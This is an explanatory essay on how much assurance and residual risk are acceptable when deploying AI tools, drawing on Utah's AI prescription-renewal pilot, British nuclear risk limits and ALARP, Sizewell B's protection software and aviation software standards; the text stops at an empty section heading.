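# When an AI tool is ready and safe enough to deploy: how much assurance is needed and how much risk is tolerable

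## What "safe", "ready" and "assured" mean

No AI tool is free of error, so whoever deploys one has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much evidence they need that the risk is that low. Engineers have worked on the same problem for decades with reactors, aircraft and medical devices, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Hospitals, car companies, government departments and AI developers now face it too, under rules that differ greatly between fields. The words "safe", "ready" and "assured" come up in nearly all of these decisions, and people often use them interchangeably even though they mean different things.

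### One decision in Utah

In January 2026 the US state of Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with an AI system. Patients confirm that they are in Utah and share selfies and photo ID, and a chatbot then asks about their symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Technically, neither state nor federal law lets an AI program handle prescriptions. Utah's officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, has signalled that it does not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

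In the first phase, a physician checks every renewal the system recommends. Utah has yet to decide whether to drop that check, and the decision depends on three questions. How much risk remains for patients with all the other safeguards in place? How sure can Utah be of that figure? And can the system, together with the doctors and pharmacists around it, get people their medicine?

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main numbers from the five months of results Utah has released. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a lab result. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the system would have sent a renewal that a doctor was not yet willing to sign.

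That is a rate of disagreement, not of harm. A doctor's request for a lab result doesn't show that a patient was injured, and a doctor and the machine can agree and both be wrong.

The numbers are also weak evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. A second physician looked at the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two reviewers approved. This is a generous way to count because it requires only one approval. The state has started an independent review.

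As for whether the system does its job, the Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription in Salt Lake City. The system rejected the request and referred the reporter to a video visit.

### Hazard, risk and safety

Safety engineers define "safe" using more basic terms, including hazard and risk. A hazard is a circumstance in which the system, in its surroundings, could lead to harm. For example, a patient on a blood pressure drug might start a second drug that interacts with it and not tell the chatbot. Nobody has been harmed yet, but renewing the prescription could now lead to a fall or a hospital stay. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the US Department of Defense, takes very similar definitions from a US military safety standard.

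Many engineers multiply likelihood by severity. This is useful for ranking hazards, but it can give very different hazards the same score. A 1 in 100 chance of a harm with severity 1 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harm with severity 1,000 both score 0.01, though few patients would see them as equal.

Safeguards reduce risk. Utah has several besides the physician's check: the system refers complex cases to a doctor, it may not handle prescriptions for controlled substances or change a treatment, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician, according to Healthesystems. The risk that remains is the residual risk. A risk is tolerable if the people entitled to decide accept it for the sake of a benefit, on condition that someone keeps it under control.

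Safety follows from that. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the two big international standards bodies wrote for the authors of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk which is not tolerable. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, offers a version for AI: "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". ("Acceptable" and "tolerable" mean much the same here, though some regulators separate them.)

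Only part of this definition can be measured. With enough data, someone can estimate how often the Utah system renews a prescription that it shouldn't, but Habli argues that whether that rate is tolerable depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. A patient in a rural county with no doctor nearby may accept a risk that a patient with a family physician would refuse. Habli concludes that the people affected, or representatives they trust such as regulators, should have a real part in the decision. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April it asked the state to suspend the program. So the board and those who waived the rules disagreed about who was entitled to decide.

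Habli's definition also refers to the *use* of AI. A language model has no safety level by itself. When physicians in Utah stop checking renewals, the residual risk will change even though the model stays the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that changing the prompts, the connected tools or the way people work with the output also changes the behaviour, so nobody can assess the model's safety apart from its surroundings. Habli includes the politics of the place in those surroundings, for example when a hospital relies on a tool to cover for missing staff.

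This is harder with general-purpose models. Their developers often avoid naming a purpose, and the hospital or agency that later chooses one can't see enough of the model or its training data to estimate how often it will fail. Developers do make safety arguments about the model alone, mostly about misuse. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) object in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that even a model that could help with a biological weapon leads to harm only if someone with bad intentions and the right resources uses it. That is true, but tests of the model alone can still show what it could help a malicious user do.

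### Readiness, and NASA's nine steps

A tool is ready when someone has shown that it does its job in the intended setting, with the people, procedures and monitoring it depends on in place.

The best-known measure of readiness is the technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale from NASA, the American space agency. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 7 it works in the actual operating environment. At level 9, the finished system has worked successfully in service. The US Department of Defense has long used the scale to judge how mature a new technology is.

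Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale misses most of what matters for AI. It suits hardware, which tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. An AI model can reach level 7 in a field demonstration and then fail on the first input that doesn't resemble its training data. The levels also leave out the quality of the data, how far anyone can see into the model, and whether the operators trust it too much or too little. Browne and Bailey write about military systems, and they propose five criteria that a system should meet on its way into service:

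- Alignment. The system keeps to the goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement that its commanders have set.
- Justified confidence. Test results, including results under stress and in odd conditions, support the trust that people place in it.
- Governance. Somebody is accountable, tracks versions, monitors the system in use and can switch it off.
- Data readiness. The training and test data cover the conditions the system will meet. A drone's vision model that has only seen summer images would score low for winter.
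- Human readiness. Operators have had training, know the system's limits, and have procedures for using its output.

The framework lists criteria but doesn't set thresholds for them, so someone still has to decide what counts as good enough on each. Browne and Bailey ask whether a 5% error rate is tolerable and answer that it depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only gives recommendations. They would also let a system into service with one criterion only partly met if the need is urgent and the shortfall is known.

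Even so, the complaint about data fits Utah well. Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The score is good, but treating a new medical problem in urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, which depends on what has changed since the last one.

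A tool can be safe without being ready. A version of the Utah system that referred every patient to a doctor would never issue a dangerous renewal, but nobody would get their pills any faster. The real system has this problem to a lesser degree. It referred 28% of requests to a physician, and the physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious, or about 9 in every 100 requests. (Utah's AI office said that it welcomes overcaution in a new system, which seems fair.) Browne and Bailey give a military example: a very capable targeting assistant is useless if the operators don't trust it and ignore its recommendations.

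In the opposite case, the system handles 999 requests in 1,000 correctly and in under half an hour. The doctors on call know how to work with it, and the pharmacists like it. But the remaining request always comes from a patient on a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Doctronic's co-founders have said that tens of thousands of people in Utah could use the system in its first year (Fortune, 2026). At 20,000 renewals, 20 patients would get a potentially fatal prescription. This tool works extremely well by most measures of performance, but nobody should call it safe.

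### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is the evidence and argument that give people justified confidence in a claim about a system. Confidence is separate from risk. An engineer may be almost certain that one tool fails less than once in 100 uses, and only suspect that another fails less than once in a million. The second tool may well be safer, but the engineer can't yet show it. Kapusta and colleagues tie assurance to a defined scope and to the whole life of the system, so assurance for one purpose doesn't apply to another, and somebody has to keep renewing it.

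A safety case is the usual way to document assurance. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing adopted it after their own disasters.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false. The evidence is test results, field data and other checkable facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and most problems are in the argument. For Utah, the claim might be that the system can renew these 192 drugs without a doctor's check at a tolerable risk. Part of the evidence is that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. But the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered.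 If the chatbot failed to ask about a new drug, the reviewer may have had no way to notice, and would then agree with a dangerous renewal. To repair the argument, someone would have to check a sample of cases against the patients' full records, or have doctors interview the same patients from scratch.

Writing the reasoning down makes this sort of gap much easier to spot, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for it. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues, who strongly support safety cases, report critics' charge that robust evidence for regulating through them is lacking, and concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible.

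Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases often claim a system is "no worse than" some baseline without saying whether anyone checked the baseline. At most 10% of the studies connected the claims to monitoring after release.

### Three ways to draw the line

To claim that a risk is tolerable, you need an acceptance criterion, which is a condition the tool must meet and that someone sets before the decision. There are three common ways to set one.

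The simplest standard is a fixed limit, such as no more than one harmful renewal in 10,000, whatever the benefits. Everyone can understand what it requires. But it is hard to explain where the number came from, and hard to show that the tool meets it, because a strict enough limit may be impossible to test.

Another way is to compare the tool with whatever it replaces, usually a human. The result depends heavily on the benchmark. Without the tool, a Utah patient with a regular doctor would get a renewal from that doctor, while a patient who can't get an appointment may get no medicine at all. A system could easily fail the first comparison and pass the second. Habli adds that clinicians' past performance, taken out of context, may be a poor guide to new situations.

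Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. Pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases on average and human-AI pairs in 2.8%, so they conclude that the new arrangement is no worse and even slightly better. The trial used 200 synthetic bids, so the difference is less than half a bid. They also allow a tolerance of 5%. If this tolerance applies to the difference between the two rates, as in the paper's formula, a process with 8% inconsistency, more than double the human rate, would also have passed.

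The last way is to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. British safety law relies on this idea, and the nuclear industry shows how it works in practice. In Utah, it would mean asking how much it costs to have a doctor check each renewal, how much harm the check prevents, and at what point the cost becomes out of proportion to the harm prevented.

A system can pass this test and still be far too dangerous to use. Suppose the best sign-recognition software anyone can build misses one stop sign in 200, and no affordable improvement is left. The developer has done everything reasonable, but the car still shouldn't be on the road. Combining the test with a fixed limit on risk works better than using either alone, because with only a limit, the developer can stop there even if a cheap fix would halve the remaining risk.

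### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a chatbot's limit is one harmful reply in 1,000. How many test conversations with no harmful replies would show that it meets that limit?

Call the true rate of harmful replies p. The chance that one reply is harmless is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that n replies in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants n to be large enough that a chatbot with a rate of p or worse would rarely get through by luck. The usual convention for "rarely" is 5%:

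(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So the number of clean trials has to be at least

n ≈ 3/p

A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. Each tenfold reduction in the limit therefore requires ten times as many trials.

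If the plan allows one failure, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one harmful reply, n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), to the chance of none. The sum falls to 5% at about 4,700 trials, compared with about 3,000 when no failures are allowed. The tester also has to choose the plan in advance. If the tester aims for 3,000 clean trials, sees one failure and then carries on to 4,700, a bad chatbot gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing by luck rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

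A chatbot at or above the limit would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a chatbot with a clean run has a 95% probability of being under the limit.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to bound the failure rate after any number of clean trials, and by that measure Utah's safeguards look rather thin. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If all 250 live checks were clean, the rate of bad renewals could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, which would be 120 people among 10,000 patients. If all 1,250 checks were clean, the bound would fall to 0.24%.

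Axios, Fortune and Becker's Hospital Review describe the rule differently, as 250 renewals in each class of drug. That would give each class its own 1.2% bound, whereas 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average 1.3 per drug, which gives almost no information about any one drug.

All of this depends on three assumptions that are easy to break. First, the trials have to be independent. If 3,000 test prompts reword the same 30 questions, they count as something closer to 30 trials. Second, the trials have to come from real use, so testing on urgent care cases is a problem if the system will be deployed on renewals. Third, the system has to stay the same. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on models owned by another company, which may update them without notice. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero after each update. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor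 of health policy and law at Stanford, has raised a similar worry about Utah. Once a state has accepted a system, she warns, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than at the start.

Reviewers also have to recognise the harmful replies. If they catch only half of them, the test needs 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000.

### When 0.18 is less than 0.25

The safety case template by Lee and colleagues includes a short example of a deployment decision based on numbers. An organisation has set a risk threshold of 0.25 for an AI system, and testing and field data give an estimated risk score of 0.18. Because the score is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment. The example is only meant to illustrate statistical reasoning, but it deserves close examination because this form of argument is so tempting.

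A score of 0.18 has to be defined before it can be compared with a threshold of 0.25. Suppose it is the share of test cases in which the system did something harmful, and that this happened in 9 of 50 cases. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.25 would do that well or better about one time in six, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.29, which is above the threshold. With 90 failures in 500 cases, the score is still 0.18, but the upper bound drops to about 0.21 and the system passes. Readers therefore need the number of trials as well as the score to tell whether the system passes.

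The score might also combine several kinds of risk. Lee and colleagues' study of contract bids counts nine dimensions of risk, including safety, privacy and cost. If an organisation averages these into one figure, a saving in money can cancel out an increase in injuries. A tool that causes many small annoyances and one that in rare cases causes a death could both score 0.18 and get the same approval.

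A system could score 0.18 and still be far from ready, because the number also leaves out which version the organisation tested, in what setting, and whether the staff know what to do when the system fails.

Lee and colleagues ask for much more later in the same paper. Their fuller pattern for decisions by threshold includes the uncertainty in each metric, a worst-case analysis and a justification for the choice of threshold. The short example has none of these, and the organisation that wants to deploy the system also approved the 0.25.

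## Nuclear power in Britain: numerical limits and reasonable cost

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, drew up risk limits for nuclear operators rather than letting them choose their own. It published the limits because a public inquiry told it to.

Sir Frank Layfield's inquiry examined the plan for Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast. In 1986 Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. He thought people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety regulation worked. This attitude was new, according to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Many experts believed the public couldn't grasp such uncertain figures, and some said openly that discussing them would only provoke objections. HSE published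 the figures anyway, invited comments, and revised the document in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a planned station at Hinkley Point.

HSE is one of the regulators that distinguish "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People will take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, but they want a tolerable risk reduced further when that becomes possible.

### Three bands and a limit for disasters

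HSE later applied the same scheme to other industries. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) has three bands, with boundaries that give one person's risk of death in one year:

| Band | Workers | Public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
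| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep it there, and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

The public limit covers people who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good, such as the neighbours of a power station.

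A plant could keep each neighbour's risk within these limits and still have a small chance of killing hundreds of them in a single accident. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for disasters. It treats the risk of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns that this figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and it describes all of these numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

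### Where the numbers came from

HSE based its figures mostly on the risks people already accepted. In its 1992 revision, it estimated that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coal face and roofers were near that level, and only fishermen and a few small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots were above it. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The bottom figure, 1 in a million a year, is roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which few people change how they live to avoid.

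The disaster criterion came from Canvey Island on the Thames, where HSE had studied the risk that a cluster of industrial plants posed to people nearby. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE estimated the improved risk at about 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties. The 2001 criterion uses the same frequency for 50 deaths. Casualties include the injured, but the criterion looks much stricter than the risk accepted at Canvey unless only about 1 casualty in 30 would have died.

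This method has a weakness. A roofer who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk for a wage hasn't shown that the risk is fair, and the factor of ten for everyone else is a judgement rather than a calculation. HSE more or less concedes this by saying that the people who bear a risk should have a part in the final judgement, and that Parliament and the public have to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

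HSE says the limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), far below the worker limit. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took firm action over gas because some tenants died after their landlords skipped cheap safety checks, an unfairness that an average over the whole population doesn't show.

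Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted stricter figures. HSE agreed to one of them, a benchmark risk of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public near new nuclear stations. Barnes also proposed 1 in 5,000 as the average risk for workers at a plant, but HSE would use this only as a check for managers. The average depends on who counts as a worker, so a company could improve it by including staff who never go near radiation.

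### How much is it reasonable to spend?

A plant that meets the limits must still reduce its risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave the risk in place only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

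This differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits in two ways. The burden of proof is on the employer, not the inspector, so a safeguard is required unless the employer shows that it isn't worth the cost. And a safeguard that costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth is still compulsory. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to prevent five people from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously wouldn't be.

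Most real cases fall in between, and an operator would work through them roughly like this:

1. Check the risk against the limits. If it is intolerable, no calculation of costs can justify it.
2. Adopt recognised good practice. Most decisions end here, and an operator can't use a cost calculation to avoid good practice unless the alternative works at least as well.
3. For each further safeguard, estimate the deaths and injuries it would prevent over the life of the plant, and convert them to money.
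4. Add up what the safeguard would cost the operator, and subtract any savings.
5. Divide the cost by the benefit. The operator has to install the safeguard unless the ratio is higher than a "disproportion factor", which rises with the risk.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year lifetime. A safeguard that removed the danger completely would avert an average of 0.005 deaths (20/4,000), worth £6,684 at HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death. Averting the injuries adds £2,599, for a total benefit of £9,283.

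HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 on the safeguard. The amount is this low, with 20 lives at stake, because the explosion would almost certainly never happen even without the safeguard.

Whether the company must pay for the safeguard depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If the safeguard costs £200,000, or 22 times the benefit, the company can refuse. But if an explosion is three times as likely as the engineers thought, the benefit rises to nearly £28,000, the ratio falls to about 7, and the company has to pay. HSE says that some inputs are uncertain by a factor of three or more, and it expects operators to test whether their conclusion still holds with errors that large.

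For this reason, HSE's nuclear inspectors had by 1992 found only limited use for such calculations in assessing reactor designs. The accidents that matter most are so rare that nobody can estimate their probability accurately enough. No court had set a value for the disproportion factor either, and neither the regulator nor the industry had asked for one.

### The computer that shuts down Sizewell B

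Sizewell B raised a harder version of this problem because its designers used a computer to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The primary protection system compares plant measurements with set limits and acts when they go out of range. Betts and Welbourne (1992) describe two protection systems of different design, each with four channels. A system acts when two of its channels signal for a shutdown, so a single broken channel can neither block a shutdown nor trigger one.

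Voting protects against broken parts but not against design mistakes, because if all four channels run the same faulty program, they will all be wrong at the same time.

Engineers rate a system like this by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when needed. The original target for the primary system was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. British inspectors later treated this as the best figure anyone could justify for a computer-based safety system, though they allowed for a stronger case if software engineering improved. By the 3/p rule, showing that a system meets this target through testing alone would take about 30,000 realistic emergencies in a row without a failure.

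The engineers therefore analysed the program as well as running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers one part of this work. Static analysis examines code without running it, to find errors that tests might never trigger. This analysis was retrospective because the software had already been written by others. Two engineers at Nuclear Electric, the company that ran the station, also wrote about how to show that the program stored in the memory chips is equivalent to the source code, since otherwise the reactor could run a different program from the one the analysts had approved.

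HSE's nuclear inspectors refused to let the company operate the software until it had made an acceptable safety case, as an energy minister told Parliament (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectors also published their requirements for it. The final case relied on a weaker figure for the primary system, 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and partly on the secondary system.

The secondary system has no computer in it. The primary system protects against every fault in the design, and the secondary protects against the "less unlikely" ones, according to Hansard (1989). To see why that is enough, suppose that some common fault occurs once a year. A primary system that fails once in 1,000 demands would leave the reactor unprotected about once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. If a secondary system also fails once in 1,000 demands, and the two fail independently, both will fail together only once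 in a million years. A fault that itself occurs only once in 1,000 years reaches the same figure with the primary system alone. (These frequencies are for illustration only.)

The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. If one in ten of the primary system's failures also disabled the backup, the reactor would be unprotected once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often as with independent failures.

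Two computer systems are particularly likely to have this problem. HSE noted in 1992 that programmers who work on the same task separately sometimes make similar mistakes. A study group of the government's nuclear safety advisers, which included Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, concluded in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998) that extremely high reliability claims based on complete independence between two software systems "are not believable". A backup made of conventional hardware avoids shared programming mistakes, but the two systems could still share an earlier error, such as a wrong pressure limit in the specification for both.

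The study group thought computers could make nuclear plants safer. The evidence from use was favourable, but there was far too little of it to show that any system was free of dangerous design faults. Littlewood and colleagues also warned that confidence is usually lower in assessments of software than in assessments of conventional equipment, and wanted the official guidance to take that into account.

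### Why 99% confidence may not be enough

Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues have a simple result that shows how much a lack of confidence costs. Suppose an engineer claims that a system fails in at most a fraction y of demands, and there is a probability x that the claim is wrong. If the claim is right, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most y. If it is wrong, the engineer has no idea how bad the system is, so in the worst case it fails every time. Putting the two together, the chance of failure is at most

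x × 1 + (1 − x) × y = x + y − xy

If the engineer is 99% confident that the system meets the original Sizewell target of 1 failure in 10,000, then y is 0.0001, x is 0.01, and the bound is 0.01 + 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.010099. On this evidence, the engineer can guarantee only about 1 failure in 100. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the system doesn't meet the target.

It follows that a more ambitious claim is almost useless without more confidence:

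| Claimed failure rate | Confidence in the claim | Failure rate it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | about 1 in 500 |

Making the claim a hundred times stronger barely changes the result, while cutting the doubt from 1% to 0.1% improves it about ninefold. A claim of 1 in 1,000 with 99.9% confidence is also five times better than a claim of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. So a regulator can have good reason to prefer a weaker claim held with more confidence.

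A run of tests without failures doesn't determine x on its own, because x also depends on everything else the engineer knows, including how carefully people built and checked the system.

The bound is also very pessimistic because it assumes that the protection system fails every time if the main claim is wrong, and early testing would almost certainly expose such a system. If the engineer can show that the system fails at most once in 100 demands even when the main claim is wrong, the calculation becomes 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 5,000, which is fifty times better than before. The extra evidence is quite easy to get, since a few hundred realistic tests would provide much of it.

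HSE allowed for its own uncertainty more roughly. In 1988 it calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year. Because the calculations left out things that nobody could quantify at the time, such as some kinds of human error, HSE gave the real figure as between that and 1 in 100,000. This tenfold margin covers only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of.

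### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. (Britain's regulator is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over from HSE.) The paper offers principles rather than numerical limits. The regulators want the level of scrutiny to depend on how bad the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much it can do without a human. They also expect developers to start from established safety engineering and to manage the AI throughout its life.

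The US regulator's 2023 AI strategic plan had already described four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the AI offers insight and a person decides. At the second, the AI plays a larger part in the person's decision. At the third, the AI decides under human supervision, and at the highest it acts without human involvement.

The Sizewell approach would only partly carry over to AI. Engineers could add a simple conventional system to shut the plant down if an AI controller did something dangerous. The AI would then need only a modest reliability claim, like the primary system at Sizewell. But analysts at Sizewell could read the code and check what it did. A neural network consists largely of numbers learned from data, and nobody can tell from them how it will respond to an unfamiliar fault. An AI controller would therefore lack much of the evidence that supported Sizewell's software, and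 its assurance would depend much more on testing.

### Does Britain spend too much on nuclear safety?

In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, presents his brief as a chance to build nuclear projects more effectively "without compromising safety". His team made 47 recommendations. The official summary, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025), describes a culture of complacency and "extreme risk aversion". It attributes this partly to the near-monopoly in much of the industry, which gives companies little financial reason to challenge disproportionate demands.

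ALARP was one of the main targets of criticism in the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025). Many of the people the Taskforce consulted wanted a review of how companies and regulators apply the principle. The report said that they disagreed over what "reasonably practicable" means, and that the current interpretation made people cautious and unwilling to argue, which added cost and delay.

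The final report recommends scrapping the gross disproportion test. A measure would instead have to be proportionate, given the level of risk, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The law firm notes that the court in *Quantum v Baker* had already called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a law that only requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable.

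If "proportionate" meant that costs should roughly equal benefits, the company in the chemical plant example above would have to spend at most about £9,300, down from about £93,000. The recommendation doesn't go that far, since it still includes a broad consideration of the level of risk. But it would remove the explicit weighting in favour of safety that the courts have applied since 1949.

The regulators have offered little resistance to the review. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* quotes them as saying that "urgent change is needed" for Britain to make the most of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Industry Association's *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report* also welcomes the review, and the association's chief executive calls Britain's standards world renowned but its processes costly and bureaucratic. The trade union Prospect also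 urges action in the headline of its reply, *Time to stop talking and start acting* (2025). The government has said that it will carry out all the recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027.

In its guidance to inspectors, HSE already rejects some of the habits that the Taskforce complains about. It says that ALARP doesn't require every possible safeguard or continually rising standards, and that one company's unusually strict practice doesn't become the rule for everyone. If companies and inspectors behave otherwise, the wording of the legal test may not be the main problem. The Taskforce's point about monopolies suggests the same, because a company that can pass on its costs has little reason to argue under either test.

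The old test also provides a margin for error. Suppose a company underestimates a safeguard's benefit by a factor of three. With a disproportion factor of 10, it still has to install the safeguard if the true benefit exceeds the cost. With a factor of 1, it could leave out a safeguard worth nearly three times its cost.

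## Aircraft software: one catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a much stricter target than the one for Sizewell's computer. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must happen no more than once in a billion flight hours on average. A single airliner flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

Officials derived the number from how often airliners were already crashing, much as HSE based its limits on existing risks. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems accounted for about a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. The officials didn't want new aircraft to do worse. They assumed that about 100 different failures could destroy an airliner and gave each an equal share of the risk, which comes to one in a billion hours. The official guidance describes the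 figure of 100 as arbitrary.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that at the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has roughly a 10% chance of experiencing a given failure of this kind. They consider that reasonable, since the system is probably one of many on the aircraft. But if all 100 possible failures were exactly at the limit, the same fleet would have about 10 catastrophes.

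### How severity sets the amount of work

The target, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excludes software faults. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will wear out, but programs don't wear out. A programming mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive. Regulators therefore use the severity of a failure to decide how much work the developer has to do on the software.

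The standard for this work is DO-178C, from the US industry body RTCA. It has five levels:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest tolerable frequency per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
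| Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The objectives include showing that the requirements are consistent and that each part of the code corresponds to a requirement. At level A, someone other than the developer has to confirm 30 of the 71 objectives.

Level A also has the toughest testing rule, called modified condition/decision coverage. Suppose a program opens the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if there is weight on the wheels, and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has pulled a lever. These three conditions have eight combinations. The rule requires tests in which changing each condition alone changes the result, and four well-chosen tests are enough. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough. Such tests show that every condition in the code affects the result, but they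 can't show that wheel spin was the right condition to check.

Level A requires two more objectives and more independent checking than level B, and its limit on failures is 100 times stricter. Nobody has shown that the extra work makes software 100 times more reliable. DO-178C doesn't give guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

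### Why tests can't reach a billion hours

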